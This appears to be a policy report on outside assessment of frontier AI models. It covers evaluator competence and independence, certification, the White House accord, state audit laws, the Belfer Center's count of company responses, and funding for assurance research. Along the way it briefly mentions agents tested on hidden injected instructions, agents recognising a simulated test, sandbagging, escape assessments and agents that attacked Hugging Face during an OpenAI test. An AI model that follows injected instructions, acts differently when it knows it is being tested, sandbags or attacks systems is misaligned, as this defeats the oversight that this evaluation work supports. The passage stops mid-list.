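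On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators noticed that its tools failed far more often in Farsi, and that agents that started on something harmful in Farsi often got only partway, so they did not conclude that it was more careful in that language. An agent can pass the test by recognising that a hidden instruction is a trick or by being too incompetent to follow it. The annotators expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

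The scoring rules made this worse by treating incompetence in opposite ways. An agent passed if it failed to carry out a hidden instruction, yet was marked unsafe if it failed a vague but harmless request for technical reasons. The overall pass rate therefore mixed caution with skill, and greater skill could raise or lower it. French staff tried a version of the prompt that also told the judge to check whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps separate caution from skill. An evaluator could also openly give the agent a harmless version of the hidden instruction. If the agent can't carry that out either, its "safe" result is weak evidence of caution.

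Some of the simulated tools were also unrealistic. One imitated GitHub's search function but didn't accept the commands people normally use there, so agents that knew the real site did badly. The two agents showed signs of recognising that they were in a simulation in at least seven runs in English alone.

The hacking benchmarks had simpler faults. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that staff could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. Keyword searches found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Stronger models might have worked around most of these problems, so the faults would make weak models look weaker than they are and exaggerate the progress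 between generations.

Comparing laboratories wouldn't catch the misnamed file. Someone has to read the transcripts.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

Most buyers of assurance will never read a transcript, so they need some other sign that the assessor is competent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK government considered three ways to provide such a sign: certifying the people who do the work, certifying their processes, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

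The British government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. A professional certificate shows that someone has learned a subject. Registration is stricter, because a recognised authority checks a person's skills and experience against a professional standard, as happens with teachers and lawyers. Either would help a firm show that its staff are qualified and give newcomers a clearer route into the job. BCS, the professional body for computing, had already called for registration, and Britain had recently set up a similar scheme for cybersecurity. The government suggested starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of AI assurance.

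The government thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature, so it asked a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills the work requires.

Certifying a process means checking one method, such as a bias audit, against a technical standard. The British Standards Institution already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, using the ISO/IEC 24027 standard to assess bias. Certification would make firms' work more consistent and, because the standards are international, could help British firms sell abroad. But it is expensive, which kept many firms out of the Common Criteria scheme for secure IT products. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method may cover only a small part of a job.

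The government's most interesting objection is that certifying a process now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make the process hard to change. The joint cybersecurity tests show how this might happen. In 2025, the data suggested that using more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt was a waste of money, and a standard could reasonably have set the limit there. By May 2026, models were still improving on AISI's practice networks at 100 million tokens. The tests were different, but an evaluator following the standard would have risked badly underestimating the newer models, even with a certified method.

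Accreditation, which UKAS grants in Britain, applies to the whole firm. In September 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. Such a certificate can show that a developer has an orderly way of deciding what to test, but not whether its model could help someone make a weapon or whether the certifier would know how to find out. The government considered accredited certification of management systems the most feasible option for assurance firms in the near term, because their services vary too much for a single set of technical requirements.

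The case against premature certification also applies partly to people. An exam needs right answers, and researchers don't yet agree on how to detect a model that is sandbagging. But much of an assessor's work is more settled, including statistics, handling confidential evidence and disclosing conflicts of interest. Certifying people first is reasonable if the exam keeps to subjects like these, though there is a risk that buyers will think the certificate covers more.

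### Who chooses, pays, edits and dismisses

A competent assessor may still give the wrong answer if they have too much to lose by giving the right one. A developer can influence the result by choosing the assessor, paying for the work, editing the report or ending the arrangement.

The first question about an assessor is who chose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. This overlooks government institutes, although developers mostly decide whether to give them access too. The developer may also choose what is tested. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests properly and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system, even though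 nobody has lied. The problem is worse if the firm also helped design the safeguards it is testing.

The other points of influence are easiest to see in Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture.

| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who let it in | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | No frontier developer, though some have supplied free use of their models | Anthropic, directly |
| Other business with Anthropic | No paid work | The largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
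| Who controls the report | METR, though Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | No agreed standard for what evaluators must report |
| What it would lose if Anthropic ended the arrangement | Its access | Its access, its fees and perhaps goodwill in a larger business relationship |

Anthropic's planned investment of at least $1 billion over five years averages at least $200 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the two most thorough levels of audit would cost several million dollars a year. Much of the investment will presumably go into training people and building tools, so it isn't a fee for a verdict. But an assessor could still be reluctant to risk losing that much money by publishing a damning report.

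Anthropic has reservations about this model too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither yet exists. That is a fair account of the situation in September, and it means that the safeguards against bias depend for now on the good intentions of the two companies.

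Refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent, because it still needs access to companies' models to do its work. Adan and colleagues draw on research into structural capture, in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure avoid findings that might jeopardize their access, even if nobody asks them to. When they score an evaluator's control over its resources, they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count free credits from a provider as only partly its own. By that measure, METR has more control over the money for its salaries than over its access to the models it tests.

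An assessor with other work has less to fear from dismissal. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can say this because most of its research doesn't need those relationships. Losing them could threaten the survival of an organisation whose main business is assessing frontier developers, whether or not it charges for the work.

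A public timetable for reports would also help. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. If a developer quietly dismissed its evaluators, people would notice the missing report, whereas in METR's pilot a company could withdraw without anyone outside finding out.

### The minimum conditions in the September letter

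On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories set out five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
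2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer hosts more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company may redact only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons.
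4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators are protected against retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding continues after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get what a senior employee doing the same risk assessment would get, including private conversations with staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, so Anthropic could pay Accenture and still comply if the fee didn't depend on the findings. The condition about other business is much harder to meet. Accenture is Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code by deployment, and that business is almost certainly significant.

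The condition on redactions is weaker than it appears, because one permitted reason is protecting critical intellectual property. Anthropic could plausibly have used that reason to justify its redactions to METR's acceleration assessment. The time limit may matter more, if it means companies can't delay publication indefinitely.

The letter's signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, among them Transluce and AVERI. They have an interest in rules that a specialist nonprofit can meet more easily than a consultancy with thousands of clients. That isn't a reason to reject the conditions, most of which an accountant would recognise. But other people should have a say before the conditions become a standard, including those who get access and funding on worse terms. Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1, an existing standard that the letter cites, to eight evaluations with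 African evaluators. None of the eight documented all of the standard's minimum conditions for the African participants, though Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so.

An independent assessor can also answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US nonprofit, treats independence and specificity as separate qualities and points out that a very independent assessment can be vague, while a specific one with little independence can still produce useful findings. For example, a developer's own engineers may be the first to find a serious flaw because they know where to look.

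CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways harm happens, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an honest and careful audit under such a law could make no difference to job applicants.

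### The charge of closeness, and the audit firms' offer

In September some critics argued that the established evaluators fail the independence test for a different reason. Curi reports that they objected to the ties METR and others have to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many people in AI safety come from. The critics also pointed to ties with the developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

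METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Both replies are reasonable, though neither fully answers the charge. The timing of Christiano's appointment matters less if people expect to move between the same few organisations throughout their careers. Financial auditors also come from a small profession, yet their firms have rules about family ties and taking jobs with clients.

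The two accusations imply opposite errors. Evaluators who belong to a movement worried about AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while evaluators who are friendly with developers might play it down. In its autumn review of Anthropic, METR agreed that the risk was low but called the company's evidence far from adequate, which doesn't fit either pattern neatly. One review can't rule out bias, but readers can at least look for it in published conclusions.

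Bias in the choice of questions is harder to spot. In its largest assessment, METR asked whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, a natural question for people who worry about catastrophe. Someone from a civil rights group might have asked about discrimination or surveillance. METR could answer its own question perfectly and still not address CDT's worry about neglected harms. To fix this, developers would have to admit evaluators with different concerns, as the letter's second condition requires, because more disclosure by METR wouldn't be enough.

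Accountants and other professional assessors offer an alternative. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, argues in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that existing standards such as ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work beyond financial accounts, can apply to AI, though it accepts that people may debate whether these standards are sufficient. EY's *AI assessments* (2025), produced with two accountancy bodies, also stresses the value of recognised criteria.

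Desai makes the fullest case for checking assessors. The White House accord of 29 September asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work begins, and independent review of the assessor's own work. The assurance profession has had similar rules for decades. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from greater demand for it, as would EY and ICAEW's members. Such firms already meet the requirements Desai proposes.

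The argument still holds for conflicts of interest and procedure, where most AI evaluators have less experience. A trained auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, left out any bad results or narrowed the scope halfway through. But rules on conflicts and procedure didn't stop Enron's auditors from missing the fraud, and they don't help anyone judge whether a test showed the full extent of a model's abilities. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the others need, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

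As well as considering reputation and accreditation, a public body could compare assessors by testing them. It could give METR, Accenture and Schellman the same set of models, some with planted flaws, and publish what each found and how many false alarms each raised. Medical laboratories already take tests like this routinely.

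## Who requires assessment and what happens to the findings

Even a competent, independent assessor achieves little if the developer can refuse access or ignore the findings. Developers still do most of the testing of frontier models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 frontier system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. Outside assessment happens because a company promised it, a government or customer asked for it or, in a few places, a law requires it.

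### Pledges and testing agreements

A company's own pledge is the weakest of these arrangements, because the company decides what outsiders test, who sees the results and whether to keep the promise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their internal teams' work. The company also decides what counts as appropriate. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review in July found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

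Pledges have nevertheless produced the deepest access so far. Anthropic opened its internal systems to six METR employees without a law requiring it, and most of the legal duties described below require less thorough access. GovAI points out that companies may be more willing to take part if they can withdraw before publication. But if a company withdraws because the findings are unwelcome, the public may learn only that a review took place.

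A written agreement with a government is somewhat firmer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026.

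CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

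These agreements let the government see early what new models can do, but they don't give CAISI the power to block a release, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 evaluations uncovered a serious problem, or how many of those problems the developers fixed. An executive order in June 2026 added a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, though the White House has not published its testing framework.

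### The White House accord and the Paris Call

When several companies make the same public promise, each has some reason to notice if another breaks it. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

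*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up "robust internal controls", bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Internal teams are supposed to deal with the risks that auditors find, and the committee oversees the response. The accord therefore includes a duty to respond to findings, but each company's own board supervises it.

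Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as continued self-regulation.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

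| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engaged an outside auditor and made public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, had a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, wait two years for the first report and still have met the deadline for hiring one. Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

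The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed these dates with the companies. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. The accord carries no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, though the force can embarrass the company and the administration can put pressure on it in other ways.

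The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has more signatories but less detail. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum had used the same phrase the year before. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

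Membership of these three arrangements overlaps only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all of them. Google has a CAISI agreement and signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement and signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Meta signed only the accord and is not among the five developers with CAISI agreements. Readers who want to know whether outsiders have tested a particular model therefore have to look up its developer in each arrangement, which tells them only what the company promised.

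### Buyers and insurers

Courts can enforce contracts, so purchasing terms can bind a developer more tightly than a voluntary accord. Suppose a bank will buy an AI system only if the developer provides a recent outside assessment and agrees to arrange a retest after each major update and report serious flaws within 30 days. The bank would see the assessment report, and it could cancel the contract or sue if the developer broke these terms.

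Desai wants buyers to ask who did an assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Some products already cater to this demand. The American accountancy body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines standards for AI agents with insurance, have announced a joint offering. It pairs SOC 2, a widely used examination of a supplier's controls, with AIUC's own certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retests.

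An insurer can make an assessment a condition of cover, or charge less to companies that pass one. Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to care about the quality of an assessment, since they lose money if a lenient assessor misses an expensive flaw. But this holds only for losses up to the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether an accident causes $60 million of damage or $60 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst cases.

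*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that a company using a frontier model should learn how the model performs in that company's setting, but the assessor should keep the developer's confidential information to itself. The same rule would apply to assessments for procurement or insurance.

Contracts have two weaknesses as a way to require assessment of frontier AI. Most customers are too small to dictate terms to OpenAI or Google. Purchasing terms also usually cover only the product the customer buys, so they probably would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

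### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place powerful general-purpose models on the European market. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They report to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator sees more than the public does. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

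The Act as adopted allows the largest fines described in this section, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement of these duties begins in August 2026. But the duty is vague. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term. A company that offered only black-box access could argue that it had complied, and the regulator would have to explain why it hadn't.

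In the United States, three states have passed frontier AI laws based on much the same template. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum compares these laws with a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act:

| Measure | Outside assessment | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum fine | Status |
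|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers must disclose third-party evaluations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
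| Federal draft | Audit within a year of enactment, then every six months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | Not law |

California and New York do not require outside assessments. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that California's transparency reports must cover third-party evaluations, but a developer that commissioned none can say so. In June 2026 two California legislators announced that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to create standards for such assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

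Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from disclosure to verification. Illinois was the third state to adopt the template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and it also strengthened whistleblower protections. The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, retaining and publishing the results.

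In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Because each company writes its own framework, an auditor could confirm that a company did everything it had promised without judging whether those promises were adequate. A company worried about failing could also make its framework less demanding, although it would have to publish the change.

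The fines are also small for companies this large. A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. If Brundage and colleagues are right that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, it would still be cheaper than the maximum fine for a first violation. A high-assurance audit, at several million dollars a year, might cost more than the fine for skipping it. Bad publicity and a dispute with an attorney general are probably stronger deterrents than the fines.

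The federal draft would require more, with a licensed verifier judging whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate as well as whether the developer complies with the law. The verifier would have access to unredacted material, and the director of CAISI could order further audits after an incident or to confirm earlier findings. Representatives have since introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which also proposes audits, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but neither the draft nor the bill is law.

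The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, it might block Illinois's audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit. That would matter less if federal audits replaced the Illinois ones, but Congress could keep the bar on state laws and drop the federal audits during negotiations.

Any of these laws could require audits before auditors have reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

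### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

Most of these arrangements are about getting an assessment done. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looks at what companies and governments did after assessments. Its four authors collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

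The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily object that the researchers invented the standard.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

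The public record is consistent with any response rate from 14% upwards, because the 154 would include fixes that companies made without announcing them or announced without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, their true response rate would be 57%. The study therefore can't establish that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings.

Developers have probably made some fixes without disclosing them publicly. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. A developer may also keep quiet about a fix because describing it would help attackers get around it. CAISI's work under its agreements is mostly not public, so the study may miss both findings and fixes where evaluators have the closest contact with developers.

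A missing response can have other explanations, some more excusable than others. The finding may be wrong, since faulty tasks and scoring errors are common even in careful tests. The company may have withdrawn the model by the time the report appeared. It may never have read an academic paper about its product, which is careless but different from rejecting a direct warning from a government institute. When the study came out, companies had had only about three months to respond to reports published in August 2026.

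The count may be too generous, because a company that announces a specific fix counts as having responded whether or not the fix works. OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5's safeguards could count, for example, although AISI couldn't verify the final version because its copy was misconfigured.

The authors also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that argues for deeper access. Researchers who want more oversight might require a fairly strong response before judging it proportionate. Setting the risk criteria in advance limits this problem but doesn't remove it, so it would help to have a second team classify the same findings.

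The Belfer Center finds limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is a more careful conclusion than readers might draw from the 86% figure, and the study supports it well. The lack of evidence is a serious problem because even if a company has fixed most of what evaluators found, customers and regulators currently have no good way to know.

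### Separating inaction from silence

The most direct way to check whether a company acted on a finding is to repeat the test. If an evaluator reported in March that an attack worked, someone can try the attack again in June. If it still works, the company either did nothing or tried a fix that failed. If it no longer works, the company may have fixed it deliberately, or the flaw may have disappeared because a new model was better in general.

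A comparison group would help distinguish these. Suppose evaluators retest 100 flaws they had reported to developers and 100 similar flaws that nobody had reported, and find that 60 of the reported flaws and 45 of the unreported ones are gone. If the two groups really were similar, reporting would account for about 15 of the 60. It would be wrong to keep a dangerous flaw secret for an experiment, but reports often reach companies at different times, so an evaluator could compare a developer that had already received a warning with one whose warning was still on its way.

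The retest also needs new examples of the same problem, because a developer can block the exact prompts in a report, or train the model on them, without fixing the underlying weakness. A model's conduct is even harder to retest, because the model may improve on scenarios like the reported one by learning to recognise them.

Companies presumably track reported flaws internally, with dates and the names of the people responsible. An embedded evaluator or a government institute could also read those records, count how many findings led to a change and publish only the totals. The totals would include fixes that the Belfer Center couldn't count, without revealing to attackers how those fixes work. They would not show whether the fixes worked, so the count would complement the retest.

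The easiest remedy is to require companies to respond to each finding. A company could say that it has fixed the flaw, plans to fix it, accepts the risk or disputes the result, with a sentence or two of explanation. Disputing the scoring is acceptable, and evaluators should sometimes expect it.

### What other industries do about findings

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Several of these mechanisms could start without a new law.

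When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transportation accidents, sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the secretary 90 days to respond in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for a refusal. The board can't force the department to act, but it assesses the reply and can keep the recommendation listed as open, which Congress and the press can see.

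AI evaluators could copy this now, because it requires a duty to explain but no power to punish. CAISI could add a deadline for replies when it next renegotiates its agreements, and METR could ask for the same. Ninety days would be too long. In 2025 METR reported on a new OpenAI model about every ten weeks, so a company could replace a model before it had to answer for the old one. A more realistic deadline would be thirty days for an ordinary finding and a few days for something attackers could exploit immediately.

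Drug regulators also check whether companies have fixed the problems found. If US Food and Drug Administration inspectors find serious problems at a factory, the agency can send a warning letter, which usually asks for a written reply within 15 working days. A promise to improve is not enough to close the matter, and inspectors may return before the agency accepts that the company has corrected the problems.

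*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes something close to this for AI. The company would document what it did and why, and send this to the assessor and a body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest, with effort proportionate to the problem, and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems elsewhere. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while others would see anonymous totals on matters such as recurring failures.

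The overseer doesn't exist yet, but the retest requires only that the developer keep the evaluator's account open after release and provide a correctly configured copy of the version customers use. AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that providing that copy needs its own clause. The retest costs little compared with the original test because the evaluator has already built the tools.

AI companies can't voluntarily copy the approval step in drug regulation. A manufacturer may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration agrees that it is safe and effective, so an unanswered question delays the product. CAISI's tests also come before release, but the developer can release the model even if questions remain. Requiring approval for AI models would take legislation and some agreement on what evidence is good enough. AI evaluators lack the agreement that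 drug regulators have after decades of clinical trials.

Financial audit is better at follow-up. A listed American company must disclose any material weakness it finds in its controls over financial reporting, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error could go unnoticed. Investors then look for news of a fix in the next annual report, and the auditor has to consider the same controls again. The federal draft borrows this language and would require verifiers to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". Illinois could get some of the benefit from 2029, when auditors doing a second yearly audit can check what a company did about the recommendations from the first.

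Evaluators could start a public register of findings now. Each entry could give the date, developer, severity and current status, and leave out any detail that would help an attacker. GovAI argues that detailed reports help readers judge whether a company's proposed actions are adequate, but that they take more work and may expose vulnerabilities. As a compromise, a register would show whether a company had responded even when the report itself has to stay private. The AI Evaluator Forum or a government institute could run it. Companies could decline to take part, but readers would see if a company hadn't replied two months after receiving a finding, and could ask the company about it.

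## Who pays for new assurance methods

Nobody has a reliable test for some of the hardest questions about advanced AI systems, such as whether a model is sandbagging. Developing such tests takes research, and it isn't obvious who should pay for it.

### Why companies may spend too little

As an example with invented figures, suppose an assurance firm spends £1 million developing a test for sandbagging, and each sale earns it £50,000 after costs. It needs 20 sales to break even. If six frontier developers each buy the test twice before newer models make it obsolete, the firm loses £400,000. The test could be worth far more than £1 million to the hospitals, banks and governments that rely on those models, but they don't pay for it. The firm could raise its price, but no developer has to buy a test that may show its model is sandbagging.

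The firm also has to decide whether to publish its method. Publishing lets competitors copy the test and developers train on it, but secrecy gives outsiders little reason to trust the results. Drug companies face a similar problem, but a patent lets them publish their trials and still stop competitors from copying the drug for years. A patent is much less useful for a test that may be obsolete after a year.

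The firm also needs models to try the test on. It can do early work on models that anyone can download, but only developers can give it access to their unreleased ones. Even a government institute can't count on this access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

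*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) adds that firms hesitated to invest before demand appeared because they didn't know what regulators would require or which products customers would want. Illinois's audit law and the White House accord have since made demand for audits more likely. But neither specifies which methods auditors should use, so a firm deciding whether to develop a particular test still faces much of the same uncertainty.

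Developers have the models, the money and some reason to invest in new assurance methods. Anthropic built Petri, its software for automated audits, and gives it away, so companies produce some new methods without public funding. However, a developer has less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it or delay a release. The methods that outsiders need to check developers' claims are therefore probably the most underfunded.

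### What the market figures count

By government estimates, Britain has a large AI assurance market that could pay for this research. The government estimates the market's gross value added at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. The forecast implies growth of about 30% a year. It assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, and it depends largely on how many ordinary organisations will use AI.

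The number of firms depends heavily on the definition. The government's roadmap gives 524 in one place and 161 in another, without explaining the difference. Only 84 of the 524 specialise in assurance.

Global forecasts are even harder to interpret. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use an estimate from Juniper Ventures that the market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year. The estimate covers five kinds of technology, including cybersecurity for AI systems, techniques for aligning models and labels for AI-generated content, and evaluation tools are only part of one of the five.

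The British and global figures can't be measuring the same thing. At 2024 exchange rates, £1.01 billion was about $1.3 billion, which would have given Britain about four-fifths of the world market the year before. The roadmap forecasts a British industry worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2035, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the date as 2030 when they cite it.

Neither forecast gives a separate figure for highly capable systems, but a rough calculation suggests that their share is small. If ten frontier developers each paid $5 million a year for the most thorough kind of audit, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the total would be $50 million, or about 4% of the British figure for 2024. The market could therefore grow quickly and still provide little money for frontier methods.

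### The £11 million fund and the measurement centre

The UK government announced the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025 to help fill this gap by supporting new ways to assure highly capable systems. Applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the money would support research, pilots and prototypes, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The fund is small compared with the £240 million that the government gave AISI in its 2025 spending review, as reported in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

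In January 2026 the science department, DSIT, gave a £10.5 million contract to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards. NPL is to run a new Centre for AI Measurement from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists four tasks:

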